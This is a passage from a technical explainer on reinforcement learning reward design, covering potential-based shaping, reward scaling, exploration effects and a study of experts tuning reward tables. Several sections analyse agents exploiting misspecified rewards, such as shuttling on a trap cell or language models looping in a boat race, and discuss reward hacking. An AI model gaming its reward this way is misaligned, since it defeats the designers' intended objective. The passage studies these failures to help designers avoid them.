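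### The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell

The repaired table works because the designer has in effect given each cell a height (0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right) and rewards the agent for climbing exactly as much as it penalises the agent for descending. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer picks any number Φ(s), called the potential, for each state s, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

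F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever the potential, the optimal policies stay the same. The proof starts from the Bellman optimality equation for the original table:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( R + γ × max Q(s′, a′) )

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the brackets, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × max [Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)] )

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped table, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). For γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so the values Q(s, a) − Φ(s) are the optimal Q-values under the shaped table. Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in state s, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the same identity holds for the values of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays within the same margin of the optimum.

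The result predates its use in reinforcement learning. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace a similar theorem to Porteus, who published it in 1975 as the "transformation method".

#### Why waiting does not pay

Adding up F along a run shows what happens to the return. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves, and the discounting makes the two cancel. For a run of T moves, only the two ends remain:

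total shaping reward = γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

For example, suppose the potential is minus the number of moves to the goal, and γ = 0.95. A robot that waits forever four moves from the goal receives a shaping reward of −0.95 × 4 + 4 = 0.2 at every step, for a discounted sum of 0.2/0.05 = 4. A robot that walks to the goal receives 1.15, 1.10, 1.05 and 1.00, and the discounted sum of these is also 4. Shaping adds the same amount to both returns, so which robot has the higher return depends only on the original table.

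The γ in the formula is easy to forget. Using Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the correct value at every step. With the potential above, this is a penalty of 0.05 per step for each move between the robot and the goal. A robot four moves away would lose an extra 0.2 per step, twice the ordinary step penalty in the nine-cell grid. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) does not claim that its machine-written rewards preserve the optimal policy, partly because they leave out this γ correction.

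The potential can even change during training without changing the best policy, provided each shaping reward uses the old state's potential from when the agent left it and the new state's potential from when the agent arrived. The shaping terms then still cancel. Devlin and Kudenko established this condition in 2012, and Bahrpeyma (2026) sets it out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

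### What the converse says

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change other than adding a potential-based reward or rescaling the whole table "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made". Every added reward that does not come from a potential makes a bad policy optimal in some task, though not necessarily in the task at hand.

In the four-cell chain, a bonus of 1 for moving right, with no penalty for moving left, does not come from a potential. But a round trip still has a total reward of −1, so the agent still does best to walk straight to the goal. Any bonus below 2 is safe here, and a designer who knows the step reward can check that. A bonus of 1 would fail in a chain with a step reward of −0.1.

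Designers who can assume more about the task can also use shaping that isn't potential-based and still leave the best policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma warns that people sometimes misread the converse as saying that all useful shaping has to be potential-based. A later version of the notes *Reward Shaping* adds that the original proof relies on an assumption about the transition probabilities, and credits *Calculus on MDPs* with a similar converse under weaker assumptions.

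### Choosing a potential for a grid

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, because the shaped values are then zero everywhere and the agent only has to work out the next move. A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate of them.

Ng and colleagues tested this on a square grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. Each step gave −1, with no discounting. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction, so an attempt to approach the goal made about 0.8 cells of progress on average. They therefore estimated the value of a cell as

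Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal, counted in horizontal and vertical moves) / 0.8

and compared learning without shaping, with Φ₀ and with half of Φ₀.

| Potential | Step towards the goal | Step away from it | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 0.5Φ₀ | −0.375 | −1.625 | −2 |
| Φ₀ | +0.25 | −2.25 | −2 |

The entry for a step towards the goal changes sign between the second and third rows, but a wasted pair of moves loses 2 under all three tables. The optimal policy is therefore the same under all three, and the potential affects only how the agent learns it.

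In a second grid, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag, which acts as a bonus. The agent can collect each bonus only once, because the state records which flags it already has.

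### Runs that end

The total shaping reward includes a term for the potential of the last state. Discounting shrinks this term to zero in a run that never ends, but when a run does end, the term can differ between terminal cells and so change which one the best policy leads to.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states, each one move from a state whose potential is 0. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. After shaping, the first gives 1,000γ and the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, even though its original reward is lower.

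The remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Grześ had earlier proposed making the last shaping reward zero instead, but then the potentials of the cells beside the exits cause the same problem. The rule also applies to a state where a time limit ends a run, though that state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another run.

Setting the potential of terminal states to zero can produce odd-looking entries. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use potentials that rise from −1 at the start towards 0 at the goal, in a grid where lava ends the run. With a potential based on straight-line distance, stepping into the lava halfway to the goal gives a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about +0.12. But the discounted shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the run ends in lava or at the goal, so they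 never make the lava the optimal choice.

### Scaling and shifting the whole table

Multiplying every entry in the table by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged because it keeps runs, and gambles over runs, in the same order of preference. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this holds whatever the transition probabilities are. The designer also has to scale any penalty that the code applies outside the table.

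Adding a constant k to every entry also leaves the best policy unchanged in a discounted task that never ends, because every return rises by the same amount, k/(1 − γ). This is a special case of potential-based shaping in which every state has the potential Φ = k/(γ − 1), so γΦ − Φ equals k.

When runs end, the terminal cell has to have a potential of zero, and the same constant no longer fits the formula. A run of n moves gains k once per move, so longer runs gain more. In the nine-cell grid with γ = 0.95, suppose the designer dislikes negative step rewards and adds 0.3 to every entry. The goal is now worth 10.3, an ordinary cell +0.2, the charging cell +0.8 and the forbidden cell −9.7. All the differences between the entries are as before. These are the returns from the start:

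| Table | Walk to the goal | Shuttle at the charger forever |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.29 | 3.55 |
| 0.3 added to every entry | 9.40 | 9.55 |
| 0.3 added to every entry except the goal, and 6 added to the goal | 14.29 | 9.55 |

The added 0.3 makes the robot stay at the charger and never reach the goal. The best policy switches when the constant reaches about 0.29. In the last row, the goal's entry rises by 6, the value of collecting 0.3 at every step forever (0.3/0.05). This makes up for the 0.3 per step that the robot stops receiving when the run ends. Every return then rises by the same 6, so the original policy is optimal again.

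Subtracting a constant has the opposite effect. Subtracting 2 from every entry in Russell and Norvig's grid changes the exit rewards from +1 and −1 to −1 and −3, and the step reward from −0.04 to −2.04. The exit rewards still differ by 2, but the step reward is now below the threshold of about −1.65, so the robot heads for the nearest exit even when it is the worse one.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

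In Q-learning, a designer can get the effect of a potential Φ without changing the reward table. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents. One receives shaping rewards and starts with Q-values of zero, while the other receives only the original rewards and starts with every Q-value in state s equal to Φ(s). Given the same experience, both agents make the same updates to their Q-values throughout training.

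To see why, suppose a robot moves from a cell with potential −2 to one with potential −1 and receives −0.1, with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.95. The shaped agent gets an extra −0.95 + 2 = 1.05, so its correction is 0.3 × (−0.1 + 1.05) = 0.285. The other agent starts with values of −2 and −1 for these cells, so its correction is 0.3 × (−0.1 − 0.95 + 2), which is also 0.285. Wiewiora proves by induction that the corrections stay equal, so the two Q-tables always differ by exactly Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state.

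The agents also behave alike if their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values. This holds for agents that always take the best action, for the ε-greedy rule, and for softmax, which gives actions with higher Q-values a higher probability. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the equivalence for neural networks or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute level of the Q-values.

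For a table of Q-values, Wiewiora recommends simply using the potentials as the initial values. This fits Sutton and Barto's advice to put knowledge about good behaviour into the initial value estimates and leave the reward alone. It also gives another reason for the rule that a terminal state's potential must be zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the Q-values of a terminal state have to be zero, so its potential does too.

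### Which tables are equivalent

Potential shaping and scaling leave the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For a given environment, many more tables lead to the same optimal policies, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes exactly which ones. To construct such a table, one can choose any value for each state, then set the rewards so that every originally optimal action has that value as its expected return and every other action has a lower one, by any amount.

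In the nine-cell grid with γ = 0.95, changing the forbidden cell's reward from −10 to −2 leaves the best move in every cell unchanged, because both penalties exceed the threshold of 1.21. But the two tables are not related by a potential or a scaling, and they can produce different policies on other grids. Without discounting, a robot would take up to 99 extra steps to avoid the cell at −10, but only up to 19 at −2. A designer who tested both tables only on the nine-cell grid would not see this difference.

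Skalse and colleagues also consider a softmax agent, which sometimes takes worse actions. Fewer changes to the table preserve this agent's behaviour than preserve the best policy. Its behaviour stays the same under potential shaping, and when the designer moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. In Gao's slippery grid, for instance, adding 5 to the reward for slipping left and subtracting 5 from the reward for slipping right has no effect, because the two slips are equally likely. Scaling the table does change the agent's behaviour. Dividing every entry by five has the same effect as raising the temperature fivefold, so the agent takes worse actions more often.

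A designer who cares about risk needs to know whether two tables rank all gambles over complete runs identically. They do so only if they differ by scaling, by potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, or in entries for transitions the agent can never reach. The tables with the two different penalties for the forbidden cell don't meet this condition, so they rank some gambles differently even though their optimal policies agree.

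Even tables that pass it can look completely different. Using the optimal values of the nine-cell grid as the potential, with zero at the goal, gives these rewards:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start, down to the middle row | −0.1 | 0 |
| Start, bump into the edge | −0.1 | −0.51 |
| Start, right into the forbidden cell | −10 | −8.79 |
| Bottom-left corner, right to the charger | +0.5 | 0 |
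| Middle cell, down to the charger | +0.5 | −0.51 |
| Cell below the goal, up into the goal | +10 | 0 |

The shaped table has no positive entries, and the reward for reaching the goal is 0. The reward for charging is 0 or −0.51 depending on where the robot comes from, so these rewards can't be listed as one number for each kind of cell. Yet every run from the start to the goal scores exactly 8.29 less than before, and the same moves are optimal in every cell. Because many different tables can specify the same objective, the +10 or 0 for the goal can be interpreted only together with the other entries, the discount factor and which cells end the run.

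## How the learning algorithm changes what a table produces

Two tables with the same optimal policy can lead to different behaviour in training, because the algorithm affects which cells the robot visits and what it learns from each visit. When a trained robot does something unwanted, the cause may be the table or incomplete learning. If the robot has explored too little, a designer who edits the table may spoil one that was correct.

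### When a pit becomes the best destination

In Jueng's 5×5 grid, the goal is eight moves from the start and the two pits are four moves from it. With a step reward of −0.1, a goal reward of +10 and γ = 0.95, walking straight to the goal returns

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) + 10 × 0.95⁷ = 6.3800

If entering a pit brings R and ends the run, walking straight into one returns

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + R × 0.95³ = 0.8574R − 0.2853

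The two returns are equal when R = 6.6653/0.8574 = 7.774. Above that value, a pit replaces the goal as the best destination from the start. Without discounting, the threshold would be 9.6.

With the pits at their usual −10, Q-learning found the optimal route within 600 episodes at every exploration rate and learning rate that Jueng tried. In the runs described earlier, with pit rewards of +5 and +20, the robot always ended in a pit. This was the optimal policy at +20, which is above the threshold and gives a return of 16.86 for ending in a pit, but not at +5, which is below the threshold.

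The failure at +5 persists because a robot that has found a pit rarely gets past it. Jueng set ε to 0.3, so the robot makes any particular random move with a probability of 7.5%. Once it has learned the way to the nearest pit from every cell, it can reach the goal only by making at least four random moves away from the pits. The chance of any one such route is below 1 in 30,000 per episode. A robot that always moved at random would reach the goal before a pit much more often, in about 5.5% of episodes. Q-learning can learn the best policy from random behaviour, so it could learn from those episodes.

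### Solve the table, then compare

Jueng first misread the +5 result as reward hacking, in which the robot exploits a badly chosen reward. Comparing the learned policy with an exact solution corrected the mistake. The exact solution for a small grid takes seconds to compute. The designer sets every cell's value to zero, then applies the Bellman equation to all the cells repeatedly until the values stop changing. These values determine the best moves in each cell. Several moves often tie for best, so a learned move counts as correct if it matches any of them.

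If the optimal policy does the task but the learned policy does not, the robot needs more exploration, longer training or better starting values. If the optimal policy itself does the wrong thing, the reward table has to change.

When a task is too large to solve, the designer can still compare the return of the intended behaviour with the return of the behaviour the robot learned. If the intended behaviour scores higher, training has failed to find an optimal policy, although some other unwanted behaviour might score higher still. If the learned behaviour scores higher, better training won't produce the intended behaviour.

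Çağatan and Zhao also trained language models by reinforcement learning on the boat race, where the models settled into a rewarding loop and never tried completing laps. They call this an exploration failure and found that larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, did the same. There is reason to doubt this diagnosis, because looping and completing laps earn exactly the same reward in the original boat race. A model that explored more and discovered the laps would earn no more by switching to them.

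### A trap the robot can enter again and again

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses a grid with almost the same numbers as the edited pit grid. The goal is worth +10, each step gives −0.1 and γ is 0.95. A "trap" cell that the robot is supposed to avoid is worth +4, or +8 in a harder version. In the 6×6 grid, the trap is six moves from the start, and the goal is ten moves from the start, in the far corner.

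If the trap ended the run, the threshold would again be 7.774, because the trap is four moves closer than the goal, just as the pits are. A robot that went to a +4 trap would be showing an exploration failure, and one that went to a +8 trap would be following the table correctly. But Singha's episodes end only at the goal or after 40 steps, so the robot can step off the trap and back on to collect the reward again:

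| Behaviour from the start | Return, γ = 0.95, no step limit | Return over 40 steps, no discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, avoiding the trap | 5.6 | 9.1 |
| Back and forth at a +4 trap | 30.5 | 69.8 |
| Back and forth at a +8 trap | 62.3 | 141.8 |

Both versions of the table are misspecified, because any trap reward above about 0.96 makes shuttling better than going to the goal. Standard Q-learning averaged 16.2 trap visits per episode, close to the maximum of 18. Singha describes this as "premature convergence" to a local optimum, which would suggest that a better solution exists, but going straight to the goal is far worse under the table's rewards.

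Singha's remedy is to train five sets of Q-values and give less weight to actions where the five disagree, or where three simulated human raters disagree about the reward. Trap visits fell to nearly zero. However, one rater was programmed to give answers five times as noisy in the trap as elsewhere, so the raters' disagreement strongly indicated which cell's reward was doubtful. The experiment shows that a robot can learn to give less weight to a reward that raters flag as doubtful, but not that the method can find a bad entry by itself.

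Some of the reported results are also inconsistent. The robot's return under the reward table is 9.1, exactly what it would earn by reaching the goal in ten moves. Its true return is −4.0, what it would earn from 40 ordinary steps without reaching the goal. In the 10×10 grid, the mean reward is 1.23, but a run that reaches the goal within the 80-step limit earns at least 2.1. Many of those runs must have missed the goal, so the robot may have avoided the traps without learning the task.

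### Small rewards that lead away from the goal

A reward table can make the right policy optimal and still make it very hard to find. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) compares three versions of a grid in which the robot has just enough time to reach a goal 13 moves away. In all three, the goal is worth 1 and the best policy is to walk straight to it.

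In one version, only reaching the goal earns a reward. A robot moving at random has about a 1 in 67 million chance of following any particular 13-move route. Another version adds small rewards, or breadcrumbs, along the way, each worth about 0.04 the first time the robot reaches it. If the breadcrumbs are three moves apart, a robot moving at random has a 1 in 64 chance of making the three correct moves to the next one.

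The remaining version has a trail of small "breadcrumb" rewards leading into the wrong corner. An ε-greedy robot learns to follow the trail and keeps following it. The number of episodes it needs to find the goal grows exponentially with the length of the route, much as in the grid with +5 pits. The breadcrumbs are too small to change the optimal policy, so checking the table alone would not reveal the problem.

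### Two routes past the same cliff

Different algorithms can also learn different routes even after enough training. The standard example is cliff walking, which uses a grid of four rows and twelve columns. The start is in the bottom-left corner, the goal is in the bottom-right, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff gives −100 and sends the robot back to the start. Moves always succeed, and there is no discounting.

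The best route goes up one row, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, for 13 moves and a return of −13. Q-learning learns this route. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, learns a longer one further from the edge. Its name stands for state, action, reward, state, action, the five items in its update:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) )

Here a′ is the action the robot actually takes next; Q-learning uses the best available action instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Q-learning therefore estimates the value of always choosing the best action, even while the robot is still making random moves, whereas Sarsa estimates the value of the robot's actual behaviour, including those moves.

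With ε = 0.1, the robot steps down at random 2.5% of the time in each cell beside the cliff, so it has about a 22% chance of falling over ten such cells. This risk lowers the expected return by about 2.5 at each step along the edge, while moving one row further up adds only two steps at −1 each. The safer route therefore has the higher return for a robot that keeps exploring. The edge is better for such a robot only when ε is below about 0.008. If ε gradually falls to zero while the robot keeps trying every action, Sarsa also converges to the optimal route.

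Q-learning's route saves a few steps and suits a robot that will stop exploring after training, but Sarsa's is the better choice when a physical robot has to learn beside a real drop, because it causes fewer falls.

Raising the cliff penalty won't make Q-learning learn the safer route. A designer who saw the robot falling during training might change −100 to −1,000, but the route along the edge would still be the shortest safe one for a robot that makes no random moves. The robot would keep falling at the same rate, and each fall would lower the return more. Reducing ε or switching to Sarsa would make falls less frequent.

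### When scaling a table changes learning

Multiplying every reward in the table by the same positive number never changes the optimal policy, but it can change how the robot explores. An ε-greedy robot whose Q-values all start at zero is unaffected. If every reward is ten times as large, every correction to its Q-values is too, so the Q-values keep the same order and the robot makes the same choices.

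Starting values other than zero break this symmetry. Suppose every Q-value in the grid with +5 pits starts at 10. No action there is worth more than 10, so untried actions look at least as good as they are, and the robot keeps testing alternatives until it finds the goal. If the designer multiplies the table by ten but leaves the starting values at 10, the effect is the same as starting at 1 in the original grid. A pit now looks better than an untried action, and the robot may settle there again.

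Scaling also matters when the robot chooses by softmax. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the usual rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power β × Q(s, a). Here β is one divided by the temperature, so scaling the rewards has the same effect as scaling β. These are the choice probabilities at the start of the nine-cell grid, using the correct Q-values and β = 1:

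| Table multiplied by | Down, the best move | Bump into an edge | Right, into the forbidden cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| 1 | 46% | 54% | 0.007% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 1.2% | Practically 0% |

With the original table, the robot wastes more than half of its moves at the start because bumping into an edge is worth only 0.51 less than the best move. Dividing the table by ten makes it walk into the forbidden cell about one time in eight. A designer who rescales the rewards must therefore rescale β in the opposite direction to keep the same behaviour. Softmax can also stop Sarsa's Q-values from ever becoming stable, as happens in a small task in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*.

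The same relation holds in tree search, where a program plans by simulating possible moves. *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies* (2025) notes that in UCT, a common tree search method, multiplying the rewards by a number is equivalent to dividing the exploration setting by that number.

Some methods deliberately change the reward scale during training. *Reward Inflation* (2026) multiplies rewards by a factor that rises over time. The agent also learns from stored experience, where older rewards keep their smaller factors, so recent rewards influence the Q-values more than old ones.

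### Why step penalties help the robot explore

Subtracting a constant b from every reward can also make the robot explore more. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in a task that never ends, this is equivalent to raising every starting Q-value by b/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, a shift of −0.1 has the same effect as starting every Q-value 2 higher. Each action the robot tries then looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried. Adding a constant instead keeps the robot with familiar actions.

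Sun and colleagues tested a negative shift in a maze where the only reward was +1 for reaching the far corner. With the shift, Q-learning found the goal much sooner than without it, and sooner than with a common method that gives a bonus for rarely visited states. The shift was harmless there because the goal was the only reward. In a grid with a bad exit as well as a good one, a large enough shift would make the nearest exit optimal.

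Koenig and Simmons prove in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that penalising each action, or changing the starting values, can make an intractable search for a goal manageable. If the starting values are zero and only the goal is rewarded, the agent has nothing to guide it until it reaches the goal by accident, which can take exponentially longer as the number of states grows. Penalising every action leads the agent to avoid repeating what it has already tried, so the search time grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

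### Designing a table for fast learning

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, looked for properties that make a reward table faster to learn from. They began with Russell and Norvig's slippery grid and a target policy, and generated about 10 million random tables, each with a separate number between −1 and 1 for every cell. Only about 5,000, or 0.05%, made the target policy optimal.

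They then ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps with each of those 5,000 tables and counted how often the robot's preferred action matched the target policy, a measure that is not calculated from the numbers in the table. The counts varied widely, even though all the tables had the same optimal policy.

The action gap and the subjective discount helped explain the differences. The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. When it is large, errors in the Q-values are less likely to make the robot choose the wrong action. The subjective discount is the lowest value the discount factor γ can reach, as it is lowered, before the optimal policy changes. When it is low, the robot can choose correctly without looking far ahead.

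A corridor of 60 cells with the goal at one end illustrates the action gap. At γ = 0.95, Sowerby and colleagues report these gaps:

| Table | Goal | Every other cell | Action gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | +1 | 0 | 0.0024 |
| Step penalty | 0 | −1 | 0.0485 |
| Both | +1 | −1 | 0.0509 |

The gap is smallest at the far end of the corridor. With only a goal reward, a wasted move there delays the +1 by one step, which reduces its small discounted value by 5%. With a step penalty, a wasted move adds another −1 to the run, which makes the gap 20 times as large. Multiplying a table by ten would widen its gap tenfold but would not help an ε-greedy robot whose value estimates start at zero. The comparison between the two tables is meaningful because all rewards must lie between −1 and 1.

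#### Calculating the rewards

To find good tables directly, they used linear programming, which finds the best values under linear constraints. The program chooses the rewards that make the action gap as large as possible. In every state, the target action's value must exceed that of every alternative by at least this gap, both at the real γ and at a chosen lower discount factor. Repeating the calculation with different lower discount factors gives a range of tables to compare.

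For Russell and Norvig's grid, this produced a step reward of −0.0223, a goal reward of +0.6119 and a lava penalty of −1, in place of the usual −0.04, +1 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, the robot's preferred action was correct 88,364 times with the new table and 83,666 times with the usual one, averaged over 100 runs. Learning was fastest at an intermediate subjective discount, not at the lowest possible one.

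Sowerby and colleagues draw three principles from their experiments:

- Penalising each step leads to faster learning than rewarding only the goal.
- Rewards for subgoals should increase as the robot gets closer to the goal.
- Giving every state its own reward helps only if the designer chooses the numbers carefully.

The advice about subgoals was tested by marking every third cell of the corridor as a subgoal. Giving each marked cell −0.7 instead of −1 made learning slower than having no subgoals at all, while rewards that rose towards the goal made it much faster. When every cell could have its own reward, the program produced a jagged pattern in which all the rewards before the goal were negative, so the robot gained nothing by lingering. Another table with a reward in every cell, but an action gap close to zero, performed much worse.

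The method requires the transition probabilities and the target policy, and a designer who has both could program the policy directly. So the method is more useful for discovering principles than for filling in a table for a new task. The linear program also requires the target policy to remain optimal, which raising the step penalty by hand does not guarantee.

The reward table that makes the robot learn fastest may also change during training. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, choose new rewards in each round according to how much they should improve the robot's current policy. They constrain the new rewards so that any policy that is optimal under them is also optimal under the original ones. The rewards can therefore adapt to the robot without changing the task.

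## What happens when experts tune a table by trial

Designers rarely solve a table exactly before using it. They write a first version, train an agent, watch what it does, change some numbers and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues found that 22 of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, all of whom had recently designed a reward function, had refined it this way. The researchers then studied how this process affects the tables, first with thousands of training runs and then by watching 30 experts at work.

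### The Hungry Thirsty grid

Both parts of the study use Hungry Thirsty, a small grid that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in 2009. Food lies in one randomly chosen corner and water in another, and walls block some of the moves. The agent has 200 steps, and at each one it can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty, and it removes hunger for a single step. Drinking at the water removes thirst, which returns with a probability of 10% per step.

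Performance is measured as the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, and the true objective is to maximize that number. A good agent eats until it becomes thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back to the food.

The reward table has four entries and ignores the agent's position:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither]

The table [0, 0, 1, 1] encodes the objective directly, giving the agent one point for every step without hunger. Designers have an obvious reason to try other tables, since this one gives nothing for drinking, which the agent must do to keep eating.

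### Tables that work in one setting and fail in another

Booth and colleagues define a learning context as an algorithm, its settings and the task. A reward table is overfitted to one context if it performs better than another table in that context but worse across a wider range of contexts.

To look for overfitting, they filled the four entries with values between −1 and 1 and discarded tables that obviously reward the wrong behaviour, leaving 5,196 tables. They trained ten Q-learning agents with each table for 2,000 episodes and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. They scored each table by the total number of steps without hunger during training, so a table that led to the right policy only near the end scored badly.

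They also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks: A2C, PPO and DDQN, a variant of the deep Q-network. These take much longer to train, so this comparison used only 107 tables. The experts wrote all of them in the second part of the study, and all are correct when food and water are close together.

They ranked the tables by score in each context, then used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed for each pair of contexts. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

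| Contexts compared | Number of tables | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
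| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that if one table beats another at γ = 0.99, it has about a 54% chance of also beating it at γ = 0.8, only slightly above the 50% expected from random ordering.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because ten runs give only a rough score and many tables may be about equally good. Comparing two sets of runs in the same context would show how much is noise, but the study does not include such a comparison. But the largest differences are real. In 1,000 training runs at each discount factor, the table [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 47 steps without hunger per episode at γ = 0.8 and about 6 at γ = 0.99. A likely reason is that −1 at every step adds up to −5 at γ = 0.8 but to −100 at γ = 0.99. If the Q-values start near zero, the agent needs far more experience at γ = 0.99 to bring them down to realistic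 levels.

Other differences arise because the discount factor changes the optimal policy. With [−0.05, −0.1, 1.0, 0.5], the agents did well at γ = 0.99 and very badly at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.5, a thirsty agent at the water does best not to drink, because drinking lowers its reward from −0.05 to −0.1 per step and the food is too far away to make up for that. Better training would therefore not help. The low correlations between discount factors reflect both failures of learning and changes to the task, whereas changing the learning rate or the algorithm does not change the task.

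The best table also differed between most contexts. At γ = 0.99 it was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is [0, 0, 1, 1] multiplied by 0.55 with 0.05 subtracted from each entry. Because every episode lasts 200 steps, this change doesn't alter the objective. When Booth and colleagues reran the leading tables 1,000 times each, the γ = 0.99 table also matched the original winner at γ = 0.5 and beat the original winner at γ = 0.8. But with a learning rate of 0.25, it did clearly worse than [−0.1, −0.1, 1.0, 0.05]. Among the 107 tables, [0, 0, 1, 1] was the best for both PPO and A2C. Overfitting is common in this grid, but the tables closest to the true objective performed fairly well across contexts.

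### Thirty experts, one hour each

For the second part, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people, mostly PhD students, from four US research universities. All had researched or used reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward table, an algorithm and its settings, and to train at least three agents while thinking aloud. Participants received $40, plus $10 if their agent's total performance over training was among the ten best.

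The first 12 participants worked on a 6×6 grid. They struggled, so the other 18 got a 4×4 one. Participants tried 4.1 different tables on average, and all but two tried more than one. Only one submitted a plain statement of the objective, although every available algorithm could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1]. The bonus may have discouraged plain statements, because it depended on performance during training and so favoured tables that make agents learn fast.

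#### Did the tables state the task?

To check a submitted table, Booth and colleagues computed an approximately optimal policy for it, using the participant's own discount factor. They considered the table valid for a layout if this policy spent the same number of steps without hunger as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1].

Of the 30 tables, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were valid when the two were as far apart as possible. The designers had asked for tables that encoded the task in every layout, so the other 16 (53%) failed to meet that requirement.

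This test is demanding because a table fails if its best policy falls even slightly short in one layout. Participants may also never have seen their table fail, since each agent trained in a single random layout and a participant who trained only a few agents could easily have missed the hardest one. This makes the participants' mistakes more understandable, but it is still a weakness of the method, because a designer who tunes by trial in the real world also sees only some of the situations the robot will meet.

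#### Did they overfit?

To measure overfitting, Booth and colleagues trained standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C with every table each participant had tried. They counted a participant as having overfitted if, for at least one algorithm, training with an abandoned table instead of the submitted one led to 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, an average of four more per episode. Of the 22 participants who had tried several tables and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted.

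One expert, P20, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1] and later submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100]. DDQN scored 138,092 with the first table and 1,031 with the second. Dividing the second table by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1], which is close to the first, so most of the gap probably comes from the size of the numbers. Rewards as large as 100 can destabilize neural network training.

The 68% figure is easy to overinterpret because a participant with several abandoned tables had several chances to meet the definition with each of three algorithms. The test also didn't account for the settings the participant had used, so it can't distinguish tuning a table too closely to one algorithm from simply picking a worse table. On a stricter measure that averaged over all three algorithms, the share was 46% (11 of 24).

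### Why P25's agent never leaves the water

Most participants (83%) filled in the table by asking how good each state was compared with the others. P25 gave the top score of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty and the bottom score of −1 to being both. P25 also judged that being "not thirsty is better than being not hungry", which led to 0.3 for hunger alone and −0.35 for thirst alone. The result was

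[−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]

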